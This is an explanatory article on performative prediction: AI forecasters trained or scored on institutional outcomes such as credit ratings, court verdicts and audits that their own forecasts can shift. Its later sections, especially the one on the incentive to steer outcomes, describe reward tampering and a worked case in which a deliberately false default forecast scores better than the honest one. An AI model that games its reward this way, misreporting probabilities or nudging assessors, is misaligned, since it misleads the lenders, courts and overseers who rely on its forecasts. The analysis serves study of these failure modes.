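# When an AI can influence the institutions that define its ground truth

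## Background: AI systems scored on the decisions of institutions

Many AI systems learn from answers that institutions produce. A developer can train a model to predict credit ratings using ratings that agencies have published, or prison terms using sentences that courts have passed. The answers that developers use to train or score a system are its ground truth. An answer that an institution issues under its own rules, such as a rating, a verdict or an audit opinion, is an institutional outcome, and the person or body that issues it is the assessor.

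An institutional outcome is a good test of a model as long as the institution would have reached the same answer without the model. That may stop being true once people start using the model. For example, a lender might set an interest rate based on a model's forecast, a judge might read a risk score before ruling, or an auditor might let software choose which invoices to examine. The later outcome is then partly an effect of the model, so agreement between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence that the forecast was good. How serious this is depends on how models learn from outcomes and on what kind of answer the institution gives.

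### Labels, rewards and scoring rules

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written together as θ. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input, such as a company's financial figures, with a label, such as the rating the company received. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a target output. The reward is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to each output the model produces. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, and the update is the same whatever the reason for the high reward.

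Developers also retrain models on newer data because the data change over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates two sources of this drift. A hospital's data may change because the local population ages, or because a triage model alters which patients turn up. The review is about the second kind of change, called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. This breaks the usual assumption in supervised learning that the data come from a fixed distribution. Retraining may then have to keep up with data that each new model changes, or it may settle on a performatively stable model, one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged.

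Forecasts about institutions are often probabilities, which need their own kind of score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write p for the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard penalties are:

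Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both. Developers who want a reward flip the sign.

Suppose an event has probability q, given what the forecaster knows. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, so the honest forecast is the unique best one, and its expected penalty is q(1 − q). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses this result to justify its scoring. If q = 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Under the log score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty more, from about 0.61 to 0.76, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster declares an event certain and it doesn't happen.

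Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities score best, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. This condition is easy to miss because the algebra treats q as fixed while p varies. If publishing p changes q, then q(1 − q) is no longer constant and the proof does not apply.

### A model trained on 5,120 resolved events

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast real events and rewarded it only according to what happened. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds training data from dated documents. Their pipeline took news articles published before a cutoff date and wrote yes-or-no questions about events due to resolve after it. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, saw only material from before the cutoff, reasoned in text and gave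 a probability between 0.001 and 0.999. A second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they call the resolver, then read later sources and determined whether each event had occurred. They did not train the resolver or show it the forecasts, and they discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence.

The reward was the log score with its sign flipped. The model made four attempts at each event, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If the event happened and the attempts gave it probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, their rewards are about −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −1.20, with an average of −0.54. The first three beat the average, so training makes the reasoning behind them more likely, especially for the 0.9, and makes the reasoning behind the 0.3 less likely. A single event can therefore reward overconfidence, but over thousands of events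 the penalties for misses are large enough to pull the probabilities back toward how often such events happen.

The 5,120 training events had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, all after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have memorised the answers. The test questions had later dates; 500 came from the same pipeline, and 293 were written by people for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, a 27% improvement. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so before training the model was barely better than that on the Brier score, and it was slightly worse on the log score. Qwen3-235B, with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. Training also reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.218 to 0.104. On the pipeline's own questions,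 the Brier gain was smaller, from 0.243 to 0.198, and the calibration gain was larger.

Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes they train on as "independent of the model", and give an election result and a court decision as examples. The description is right in their experiment because the court had ruled before training began and the model's forecasts went only to a scoring program, so they could not affect the outcome. Masking later news separately keeps the model from seeing the outcome when it forecasts. The resolver can make mistakes, but because it never sees the forecasts, its mistakes are not biased toward them.

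This protection does not extend to a model in use. Turtel and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that they trained offline on resolved events and did not evaluate feedback loops during deployment. Even during training, the protection rules out influence only from the model being trained. If lawyers and judges had been consulting an earlier version, the rulings in the next dataset would carry some of that version's influence, however carefully the developers masked the news.

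Related work relies on the same separation. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the Brier score as the reward, starting with 10,000 resolved questions from the betting market Polymarket. They estimated that betting on its forecasts would have returned over 10%, but each bet was one hypothetical share at a recorded price and could not move the market. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence. For each of 1,028 past events, it makes forecasts as of several dates and can read only articles published by each date. In their analysis of the training update, they explicitly assume that the forecasts are independent of the outcome, given the evidence gathered. Using an archive guarantees this because searching old news can't change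 the events it covers.

### A rating, a verdict and a set of accounts

The events in these datasets range from elections to remarks at press conferences. Three narrower targets show how much institutional outcomes differ.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on a borrower's ability and willingness to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes how the agency rates a borrower. An analyst, often with a team, studies published reports and talks to the borrower's management. A committee then reviews the analysis and votes, and the agency publishes a letter grade from AAA down to D. The borrower pays for the rating. Researchers have trained many models on credit ratings. *CreditARF* (2025), for instance, predicts corporate ratings from financial indicators and text that a language model extracts from annual reports.

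Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained language models on Chinese criminal cases. Part of the reward measures how well the model's answer matches the court's decision on the applicable articles of law, the charge and the sentence. If S is the sentence the court passed and Ŝ the predicted one, the sentencing reward is exp(−ξ|Ŝ − S|/S), where the constant ξ sets how fast the reward falls as the relative error grows. Another part of the reward checks whether the sentence is plausible for the charge, using a standard the authors fit to the courts' sentences in their training data. *LegalEvolver* (2026) likewise adds up scores for law articles, charges and prison terms.

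Audited accounts are financial statements that a company's managers draw up and an outside auditor examines. The nearest published training set uses a wider class of documents, the filings that American listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), of which the annual ones contain audited accounts but the quarterly ones do not. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 6,109 questions about whether a risk that a company had disclosed would come to pass, and trained Qwen3-32B on most of them. The model's Brier score on 500 held-out questions improved from 0.238 to 0.198, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The labels came solely from the companies' own later filings, so if a company suffers the event and does not report it, the label is "did not happen" and a model that correctly predicted the event gets a worse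 score.

### Reporting a fact and creating a status

In that last case, an institutional record was wrong about the world. Some institutional outcomes can't be wrong in this way. In his 1975 essay *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle distinguished statements, which are meant to fit the world and are true or false, from declarations, which make something so. If an employer with the right authority tells a worker "You're fired", the worker is fired. Such a declaration depends on an institution and on the speaker's place in it.

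Searle noticed that some utterances both make a factual claim and settle someone's status. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty claims that the defendant did it and also settles the defendant's legal position. If the verdict survives appeal, the defendant is guilty for legal purposes whatever the facts were, just as a baseball player is out when the umpire's call stands. Searle explains that arguments about facts have to end somewhere so that the next step can follow, and institutions give certain people the authority to end them. *Human Social Reality and Language*, a later summary of his theory, states the underlying rule as "X counts as Y in context C". The status Y exists only as long as people collectively accept it.

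A verdict can be wrong because the defendant did not commit the crime, or because the court misread the law, in which case a higher court can overturn it. Neither error affects the reward of a model that is scored on whether it matches the verdict. When a court convicts an innocent person, the model gets full marks for predicting the conviction and loses them for correctly classifying the defendant as innocent.

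A credit rating is much closer to a plain report, because default risk exists whether or not anyone grades it. S&P Global Ratings stresses that its grades are relative opinions and not exact default probabilities, so one default by an AA-rated company does not refute the grade, but it would be refuted if AA companies defaulted as often as BBB companies. The agency compares its grades with actual defaults and publishes the results every year. *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025) reports that 91.7% of the rated companies that defaulted in 2024 were rated CCC+ or below beforehand. Still, a rating is partly a status. Regulators and investors generally treat BBB− and above as "investment grade", and some funds set their limits by such grades, so a company rated above the line gets the benefits whether or not it deserves them.

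Audited accounts fall in between. Their figures for sales and debts can be checked against contracts and bank records. The auditor's opinion is a claim about those figures, but issuing it also makes the accounts audited, and lenders then rely on them. The figures can be true or false whether the auditor followed every required procedure or was careless.

These differences affect whether anyone would notice a model's influence. If a model nudges a rating committee toward generous grades and default risk stays the same, borrowers will eventually default more often than their grades imply, though this may take years. Court verdicts have no comparable later data to check them against, so when a model nudges a court toward conviction, the only measured change is that the model's accuracy goes up.

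### Three routes from a model to an outcome

A model in use can change the thing assessed, the assessor's evidence or judgement, or the rules.

Fybish and Susnjak give a banking example in which a prediction changes the outcome being assessed. A model scores a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments cause the default. The default is recorded accurately, but it is a poor check on the model because the applicant might have repaid a cheaper loan. Credit ratings can work the same way, since borrowers with lower grades typically pay more interest. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. A hospital warned that a patient is likely to be readmitted follows up, the patient stays well, and the forecast looks wrong because the hospital acted on it. There is less room for this kind of influence over court verdicts, since the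 alleged crime has already happened, than over company accounts, where managers who know what a model looks for have all year to change the business.

An AI can influence the evidence or judgement behind an assessment without changing the thing being assessed. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay on AI systems that infer mental states, Kim (2026) argues that a clinician's later diagnosis is not an independent check if the clinician has already seen the model's classification. The same is true of a judge who has read a risk score, or a rating analyst who starts from a model's suggested grade. A model can also limit the evidence an assessor sees. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves doesn't learn how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and an auditor who examines only the transactions a model flagged will not find errors among the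 rest.

Institutions can also change the rules that determine a label. An agency might revise its rating criteria, a legislature might redefine an offence, or an accounting body might alter the point at which a sale becomes revenue. The same company or conduct can then be classified differently on the same evidence. A model could contribute to such a change in mundane ways, for example if an agency dropped criteria that its software handles badly. A rule change applies to every later case, and older labels in the training data no longer mean the same thing as new ones.

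In practice the routes will often operate together, and a rise in agreement between model and institution does not show which one caused it. Kim suggests separating them with an experiment that generates a prediction in every case but shows it to nobody in some cases, discloses it without acting on it in others, and acts on it in the rest. If a rating committee's grades move closer to the model's when the committee sees the model's output, and nobody outside the committee has acted on that output, the influence came through the assessor.

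### Influence that training rewards

In the bank example, the influence is a side effect of an ordinary pricing decision. Nobody wants the default, and the bank loses money by it. Influence can also be deliberate. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Hardt and colleagues on "performative power", a firm's capacity to shift people's behaviour with its predictions. People at a firm can choose to use its model this way, steering behaviour toward whatever is profitable.

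Training can also produce influence that no person chose. This requires that the model's output reach someone who can affect the outcome, that the outcome then affect the model's reward, and that the training update credit the output that brought it about. *Future-as-Label* meets the last two conditions, but its forecasts never reach a court, so the model can't learn to influence outcomes this way. If the same training loop were used for a forecaster that judges or lenders consult, forecasts that shift the outcome toward what they predict could earn more reward than forecasts that only describe what was likely, and training would then reinforce them. Past a certain point this becomes reward tampering, which means raising one's reward by interfering with the process that determines it instead of doing the intended task.

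It is hard to tell from outcomes alone whether a system has learned to influence them or merely happens to do so, because the borrower defaults on an expensive loan either way. The two cases differ in what further training does. If the influence is a side effect, the bank's next model is trained on defaults that the bank's high rates helped to cause, and it learns that such applicants default. It may then keep scoring them as bad risks, even though nothing in its training rewarded causing a default.

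## Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When a bank retrains its model on defaults that its own high interest rates helped to cause, the new model sets the rates that affect the next round of defaults. This loop might never settle, in which case every model is out of date soon after the bank starts using it. Or it might settle on a poor model. Most of the mathematics on both problems uses the framework from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020).

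### Stable models and optimal models

A training example z might be a loan applicant's details together with whether the applicant repaid, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on that example. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear once model θ is in use. For the bank, D(θ) covers who applies, what they put on the form and who defaults. The map stays fixed, so the same model would produce the same distribution of data in any year. The bank does not know the map and can learn about it only by using models and watching what happens.

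A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the data. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk, so finding it means judging each candidate on a different dataset, the one that candidate would bring about. A performatively stable model θ_PS meets another condition:

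E[ℓ(z; θ_PS)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ)] for every θ, with z from D(θ_PS)

Now all the candidates are evaluated on the same data, which θ_PS produced, and none performs better on them than θ_PS. Retraining on those data therefore returns θ_PS.

The optimal model can't have a higher performative risk than a stable model, but the optimal one is much harder to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a developer can check stability by refitting a model on the data it produced and seeing whether the parameters change. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other possible model would have produced. A developer who finds that retraining no longer changes the model therefore has good evidence that it is stable, but no evidence that it is optimal.

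### A coin that leans toward the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The number μ measures how strongly the actual probability depends directly on x, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects it. We can set μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 and consider only tosses with x = +1, since the case x = −1 is symmetric.

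Before anyone uses a model, heads comes up 70% of the time. Ordinary training on those tosses gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast of 0.7. But once that model is in use, the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the forecast is slightly too low. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which raises the chance to 0.748. The next two rounds give θ = 0.248 and θ = 0.2496. With further retraining, θ approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model's forecast of 0.75 matches the actual chance of heads.

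This stable model is perfectly calibrated, but the lowest performative risk is at a different value, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast | Chance of heads once in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the chance of heads, forecasting 0.833 when it is 0.767, yet it scores better than the calibrated model. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term penalises misstating the chance and the second is the uncertainty that remains. At the stable point, the first term is zero and the second is 0.1875. Exaggerating raises the first term to about 0.0044, but it also moves the chance of heads closer to 1, which makes the toss easier to predict and lowers the second term to about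 0.1789. Retraining never finds this improvement because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

Neither model forecasts 0.7, the chance of heads if nobody had made a forecast. Someone who wanted that number, for instance to decide whether to use a model at all, would get the wrong answer from both.

### When retraining settles down

The coin example converges quickly because the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions:

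- **Sensitivity ε.** If two models' parameters are a distance δ apart, the data they produce are at most εδ apart. The distance between datasets here is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times how far it moves.
- **Smoothness β.** The gradient of the loss, which gives the slope that training follows, changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. A small change in the data then can't cause a violent change in training.
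- **Strong convexity γ.** As a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere. It has a single lowest point, and the sides get steeper away from it.

Let ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

Suppose two models are a distance δ apart. Their datasets differ by at most εδ, so the slopes used in training differ by at most βεδ. The slope is zero at the bottom of the first bowl, so the second bowl's slope at that point is at most βεδ. Since the second bowl's slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, its bottom must lie within βεδ/γ of that point. The two retrained models are therefore at most ρδ apart, where ρ = βε/γ. Each further round multiplies this bound by ρ, so if ρ < 1, retraining converges to a single point by the Banach fixed-point theorem.

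In the coin example, the gap to the stable point shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Convergence can be much slower. If each round halves the gap, 10 rounds make it a thousand times smaller. If each round removes only a tenth of it, the same reduction takes 66 rounds, or 66 years for an agency that retrains once a year.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions is violated. In one example, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ is positive, then y is positive, and the lowest loss on those data is at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round moves to θ = 1, and the model alternates between the two values forever, however small ε is. A lack of curvature only slows training in ordinary supervised learning, but it can prevent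 convergence when the model affects the outcomes.

A sudden response can do more damage because there may be no stable model. Suppose a model issues a single number θ between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is lower. A hospital would behave like this if it acted on every warning of 50% or more and its action always worked. A forecast of 1 makes the outcome 0. Retraining then changes the forecast to 0, which makes the outcome 1. No forecast matches the outcome it produces. The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, but it isn't stable because it always makes the outcome 0.

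Institutions often respond to cut-offs. Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and courts convict or acquit. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin. Students there get extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a threshold, and measured graduation rates jump at that threshold.

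However, a cut-off for individuals does not always produce a jump in the data as a whole. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes a bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score, where getting a loan changes a person's chance of default. A small change in the cut-off affects only the applicants between the old and new values. If scores are well spread out, there are few of these applicants and the overall response is smooth. The response is stronger when a loan has a large effect or when many applicants have scores close to the cut-off. When an agency rates one very large borrower near the investment-grade boundary, there are no other borrowers to average over, so the data can still jump.

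### Strong feedback and mixtures of models

If the response is strong but continuous, a stable model still exists under mild conditions, such as a convex loss and a bounded range of parameters. Retraining may fail to reach it, and for several years nobody knew whether a cleverer method would do better. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general way to find it. The hardest problems in the class include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

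Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by building a problem known to be hard into the population's response to the model. They choose a quadratic loss for which the best model is the average data point, so retraining sets the model to the population's average. They define that average as the current model plus a small step taken from the hard problem. The model is stable only where the step is zero, so finding a stable model solves the hard problem. Because the population mostly copies the current model, ρ is barely above 1. The result holds even when the data respond linearly to the model.

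The proof applies only when ρ exceeds 1 by a margin that depends on the precision required. For a tolerance of 0.001, it covers problems with ρ of about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for values still closer to 1, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. They show separately that any method that learns only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds. These are worst-case results for models with many parameters. A particular bank's model may be easy to stabilise, but no guarantee can cover every bank unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy.

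Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by having the developer keep a collection of models and draw one at random for each case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that, with convex losses, a stable mixture can always be found to any desired precision, however the population responds, even if the response is strong or discontinuous.

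The method uses "no-regret" learning algorithms, which repeatedly pick a model, receive an example and update the model. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. The algorithm has no regret if its regret divided by T shrinks toward zero as T grows. Ordinary gradient descent with suitable step sizes has no regret when the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo's mixture gives equal weight to every model the algorithm picked.

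The guarantee needs no assumption about the population because the bounds of no-regret algorithms hold even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the next example. People who respond to a model, whether helpfully or not, can't do more harm than that opponent. The proof then only has to show that the examples the algorithm saw represent the data each model produces on average, which they do because sampling errors cancel out over many rounds.

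In the cut-off example, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. An even mixture of those two models is not stable, because each has a loss of 1, while a fixed forecast of 1/2 on the same outcomes would have a loss of 0.25. If the developer instead retrains on the whole history rather than the latest outcome, the forecasts start from 0 and then run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1 in the long run, but the mixture of forecasts becomes stable and, in this case, also approaches the optimum.

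The method can need many deployments. With gradient descent and a general convex loss, halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the parameter space. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly as d log(1/gap), where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that, for high precision, no algorithm can do much better. Because the number grows with d, the algorithm needs far fewer deployments for a credit scorecard with twenty inputs but doesn't help with a language model that has billions of parameters.

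If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the earlier conditions, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in this algorithm's mixture to obtain one stable model. The developer therefore needs the randomness only temporarily when feedback is weak, but may have to keep it when feedback is strong.

A stable mixture gives the developer no reason to retrain, since no single replacement would do better on the data so far. But the models in the mixture may not be stable on their own, and the mixture may not have a low performative risk. A different model might do much better on the data it would produce, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn for their case. A court or rating agency would have to accept that two identical cases might get different forecasts by chance.

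The results also require a convex loss, and Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture leaves a gap of at least 1/4. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the theorems do not directly cover language models. Systems that act over many steps raise a further problem, because early choices affect which situations arise later. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) shows that mixtures for such systems can always reach a weaker, local kind of stability, under which a replacement is tested only in the situations the current system reaches. Mandal also gives an example in which every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

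The main no-regret argument also applies when outcomes depend on earlier models as well as the current one, as they can when courts follow precedent and agencies remember past ratings. Farina and Perdomo show that, whatever the form of this dependence, a no-regret algorithm still does about as well as the best fixed model on the sequence of data that actually appeared. Here too, the comparison leaves out how the data would have differed if the developer had used the fixed model from the start.

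### How retraining can make a model worse

In the coin example, the stable model was only slightly worse than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. When L is large, this bound can exceed the whole range of possible models and so rule nothing out.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. The outcome z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term rewards a large θ with the same sign as z, and the second penalises the size of θ. Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative, so risk falls as θ moves away from zero in either direction. The only stable model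 is θ = 0, where risk is highest.

Retraining does reach it if ε is also below γ/β. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and start at θ = 1. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, giving 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on. The performative risk starts at −0.25 and rises to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04 on its way to zero. Each round, the developer picks the model with the lowest loss on the latest data, but the data then change in response, and the new model does worse than the old one did. A developer who checked only whether each update improved the fit would not notice that the risk was rising.

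Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, in which people find their ideas confirmed by others who already share them. The loss in their example is artificial, and in many problems the stable model will be reasonable. But the example shows that convergence does not guarantee low risk, even when every condition of the convergence theorem holds.

### An assessor who copies

So far, the outcome has been what the developer wanted to predict. But an institutional outcome is often a record of some other fact, and a model can then change the record without changing the fact. A simple example shows how this affects measured accuracy.

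Suppose an assessor decides yes-or-no questions, such as whether a set of accounts contains a serious error. With probability λ the assessor adopts the system's answer. Otherwise the assessor investigates and always finds the truth. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is actually right. The recorded outcome matches the system's answer every time the assessor copies, and in a share a of the remaining cases:

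measured accuracy = λ + (1 − λ)a

If an assessor copies the system's answer half the time, a system that is right 70% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and a system that guesses at random scores 0.75. Copying raises both scores and halves the difference between them.

We can solve the formula for a only if we know λ, and we can't work out λ from how often the answers match the records. A score of 0.85 could come from a system that is right 85% of the time with none of its answers copied, one that is right 70% of the time with half copied, or one that is right 50% of the time with 70% copied. To tell these apart, we need cases in which the assessor did not see the system's answer.

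Copying also distorts comparisons with a new model. Suppose a rival that always gives the true answer is tested against the old system's records. It matches the record whenever the assessor investigated, but where the assessor copied the old system's answer, it matches only if that answer was right. Its measured accuracy is λa + (1 − λ). If the old system is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7) and the assessor copies 60% of its answers (λ = 0.6), the old system scores 0.88 and the rival scores 0.82, so a developer who chose by test score would reject the perfect model.

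This happens whenever λ is above one half. Most records then match the old system's answer, even on the cases it gets wrong. A retrained model that gives the most common recorded answer for each type of case will learn the same mistakes, so every model, good or bad, is stable by this measure.

At λ = 1 every model is stable and scores perfectly, including one that is always wrong. Every model is also performatively optimal, since none can beat a perfect score. Neither property distinguishes good models from bad ones, because the records no longer contain information about the facts, and more data of the same kind would not help.

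Retraining does better if the answers are numbers and the assessor's independent findings can pull the average record toward the truth. Suppose the system estimates a number, such as a company's losses, and training minimises squared error. If the average record for a given type of company is λ times the system's estimate plus (1 − λ) times the truth, retraining on these records multiplies the system's error by λ. The error halves each round at λ = 0.5, about a third of it is left after ten rounds at λ = 0.9, and it never shrinks at λ = 1.

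This is a special case of a result in *Partially Performative Prediction*. Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data in which a share α comes from a source the model can't affect and the rest responds to the model. They show that each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ. In the copying example, ρ is 1 and α is 1 − λ, the assessor's share of independent findings, so the factor is λ. If half the data are independent, retraining still converges with feedback up to twice the limit that applies without independent data.

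Independent outcomes help less if the world they describe keeps changing. Lee and Zrnic allow the part of the data that the model doesn't affect to drift. The stable point then moves too, and the guarantee weakens as that movement adds up. The copying example also optimistically assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. If assessors who work alone share a bias, retraining moves the system toward that bias.

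Strong copying also makes it hard to say how uncertain a forecast is. Mahrous and Di Pietro study conformal prediction, which turns forecasts into sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. They ask when these sets can be valid for the data a stable model produces. They compare two imaginary institutions that set the chance of a "yes" almost equal to the forecast, but one nudges it up by a percentage point and the other nudges it down. The two chances never differ by more than two points, whatever the forecast, so it is hard to tell from data which institution is which. Yet retraining leads to a stable forecast of 99% for the first and 1% for the second.

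For any sample size, a small enough nudge makes the two institutions practically indistinguishable. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that once outcome probabilities can move as fast as the model does, no procedure can guarantee valid sets in every case without sometimes returning the set of all possible answers, which is useless. With weaker feedback a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows as 1/(1 − s)², where s is the strength of the feedback. Compared with no feedback, s = 0.5 requires about four times as much data and s = 0.9 about a hundred times.

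In other settings, several models can be stable. For example, a low credit rating can raise a borrower's interest costs enough to make the rating accurate, even though a high rating would also have been accurate. Data collected under one stable model don't show that another was possible.

### Forecasts that fit the outcomes they cause

Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can affect an outcome and still come true. Their proofs did not give an efficient way to find such forecasts.

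Perdomo studies cases in which a forecast changes the outcome but not the features that went into it. He requires forecasts to match outcomes on average within many groups of cases, not just overall. Let p be the forecast, y the outcome and x the features. A test is a function c(x, p) that picks out a group of cases, for example companies in one industry with forecasts above 80%. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, which means its forecasts for that group are about right on average. Perdomo shows that a randomised forecaster can pass a large collection of such tests at once, even if outcomes jump in response to forecasts. If outcomes are yes-or-no and the collection of tests is suitably chosen, passing also makes the forecaster performatively stable under squared loss.

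An outside examiner who ran these tests would find that the outcomes looked just like draws from the stated probabilities, but this wouldn't prove that the forecaster understands the events or has no effect on them. In Perdomo's counterexample, there are no features and the outcome is again yes or no. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the chance of a "yes" is p + 0.01. If p is higher, the chance is p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right, because the chance is always one percentage point above or below it. But a forecaster who randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will find almost no error.

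This forecaster has a squared loss of about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%, and explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its performative risk is nearly the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 would make a "yes" happen only 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01, and always forecasting 1 would have the same loss. Both extreme forecasts fail the calibration test by one percentage point, but they have far lower losses than this forecaster, which passes. They require no knowledge of the event because the outcome follows the forecast.

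## The incentive to steer the outcome or the assessor

Retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't involve a search for forecasts that would make outcomes easier to predict. A forecaster whose pay or reward depends on the score has a reason to search for them. Publishing a forecast may be enough to steer the outcome. A system that can also write to people, prepare documents or file records has more ways to change what an institution decides.

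### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a company will default within a year, and lenders react to it. A higher forecast makes credit more expensive, so the actual chance of default after the report is q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only honest report is 0.4, because publishing it makes the chance of default 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which matches the report.

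Substituting 0.2 + 0.5p for q in the expected Brier score makes the squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line:

expected penalty = 0.2 + 0.1p

The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0 lowers this to 0.20, the lowest available, even though the forecaster knows the company then has a 20% chance of defaulting. Misstating the chance adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the lower chance of default reduces the unavoidable part, q(1 − q), from 0.24 to 0.16.

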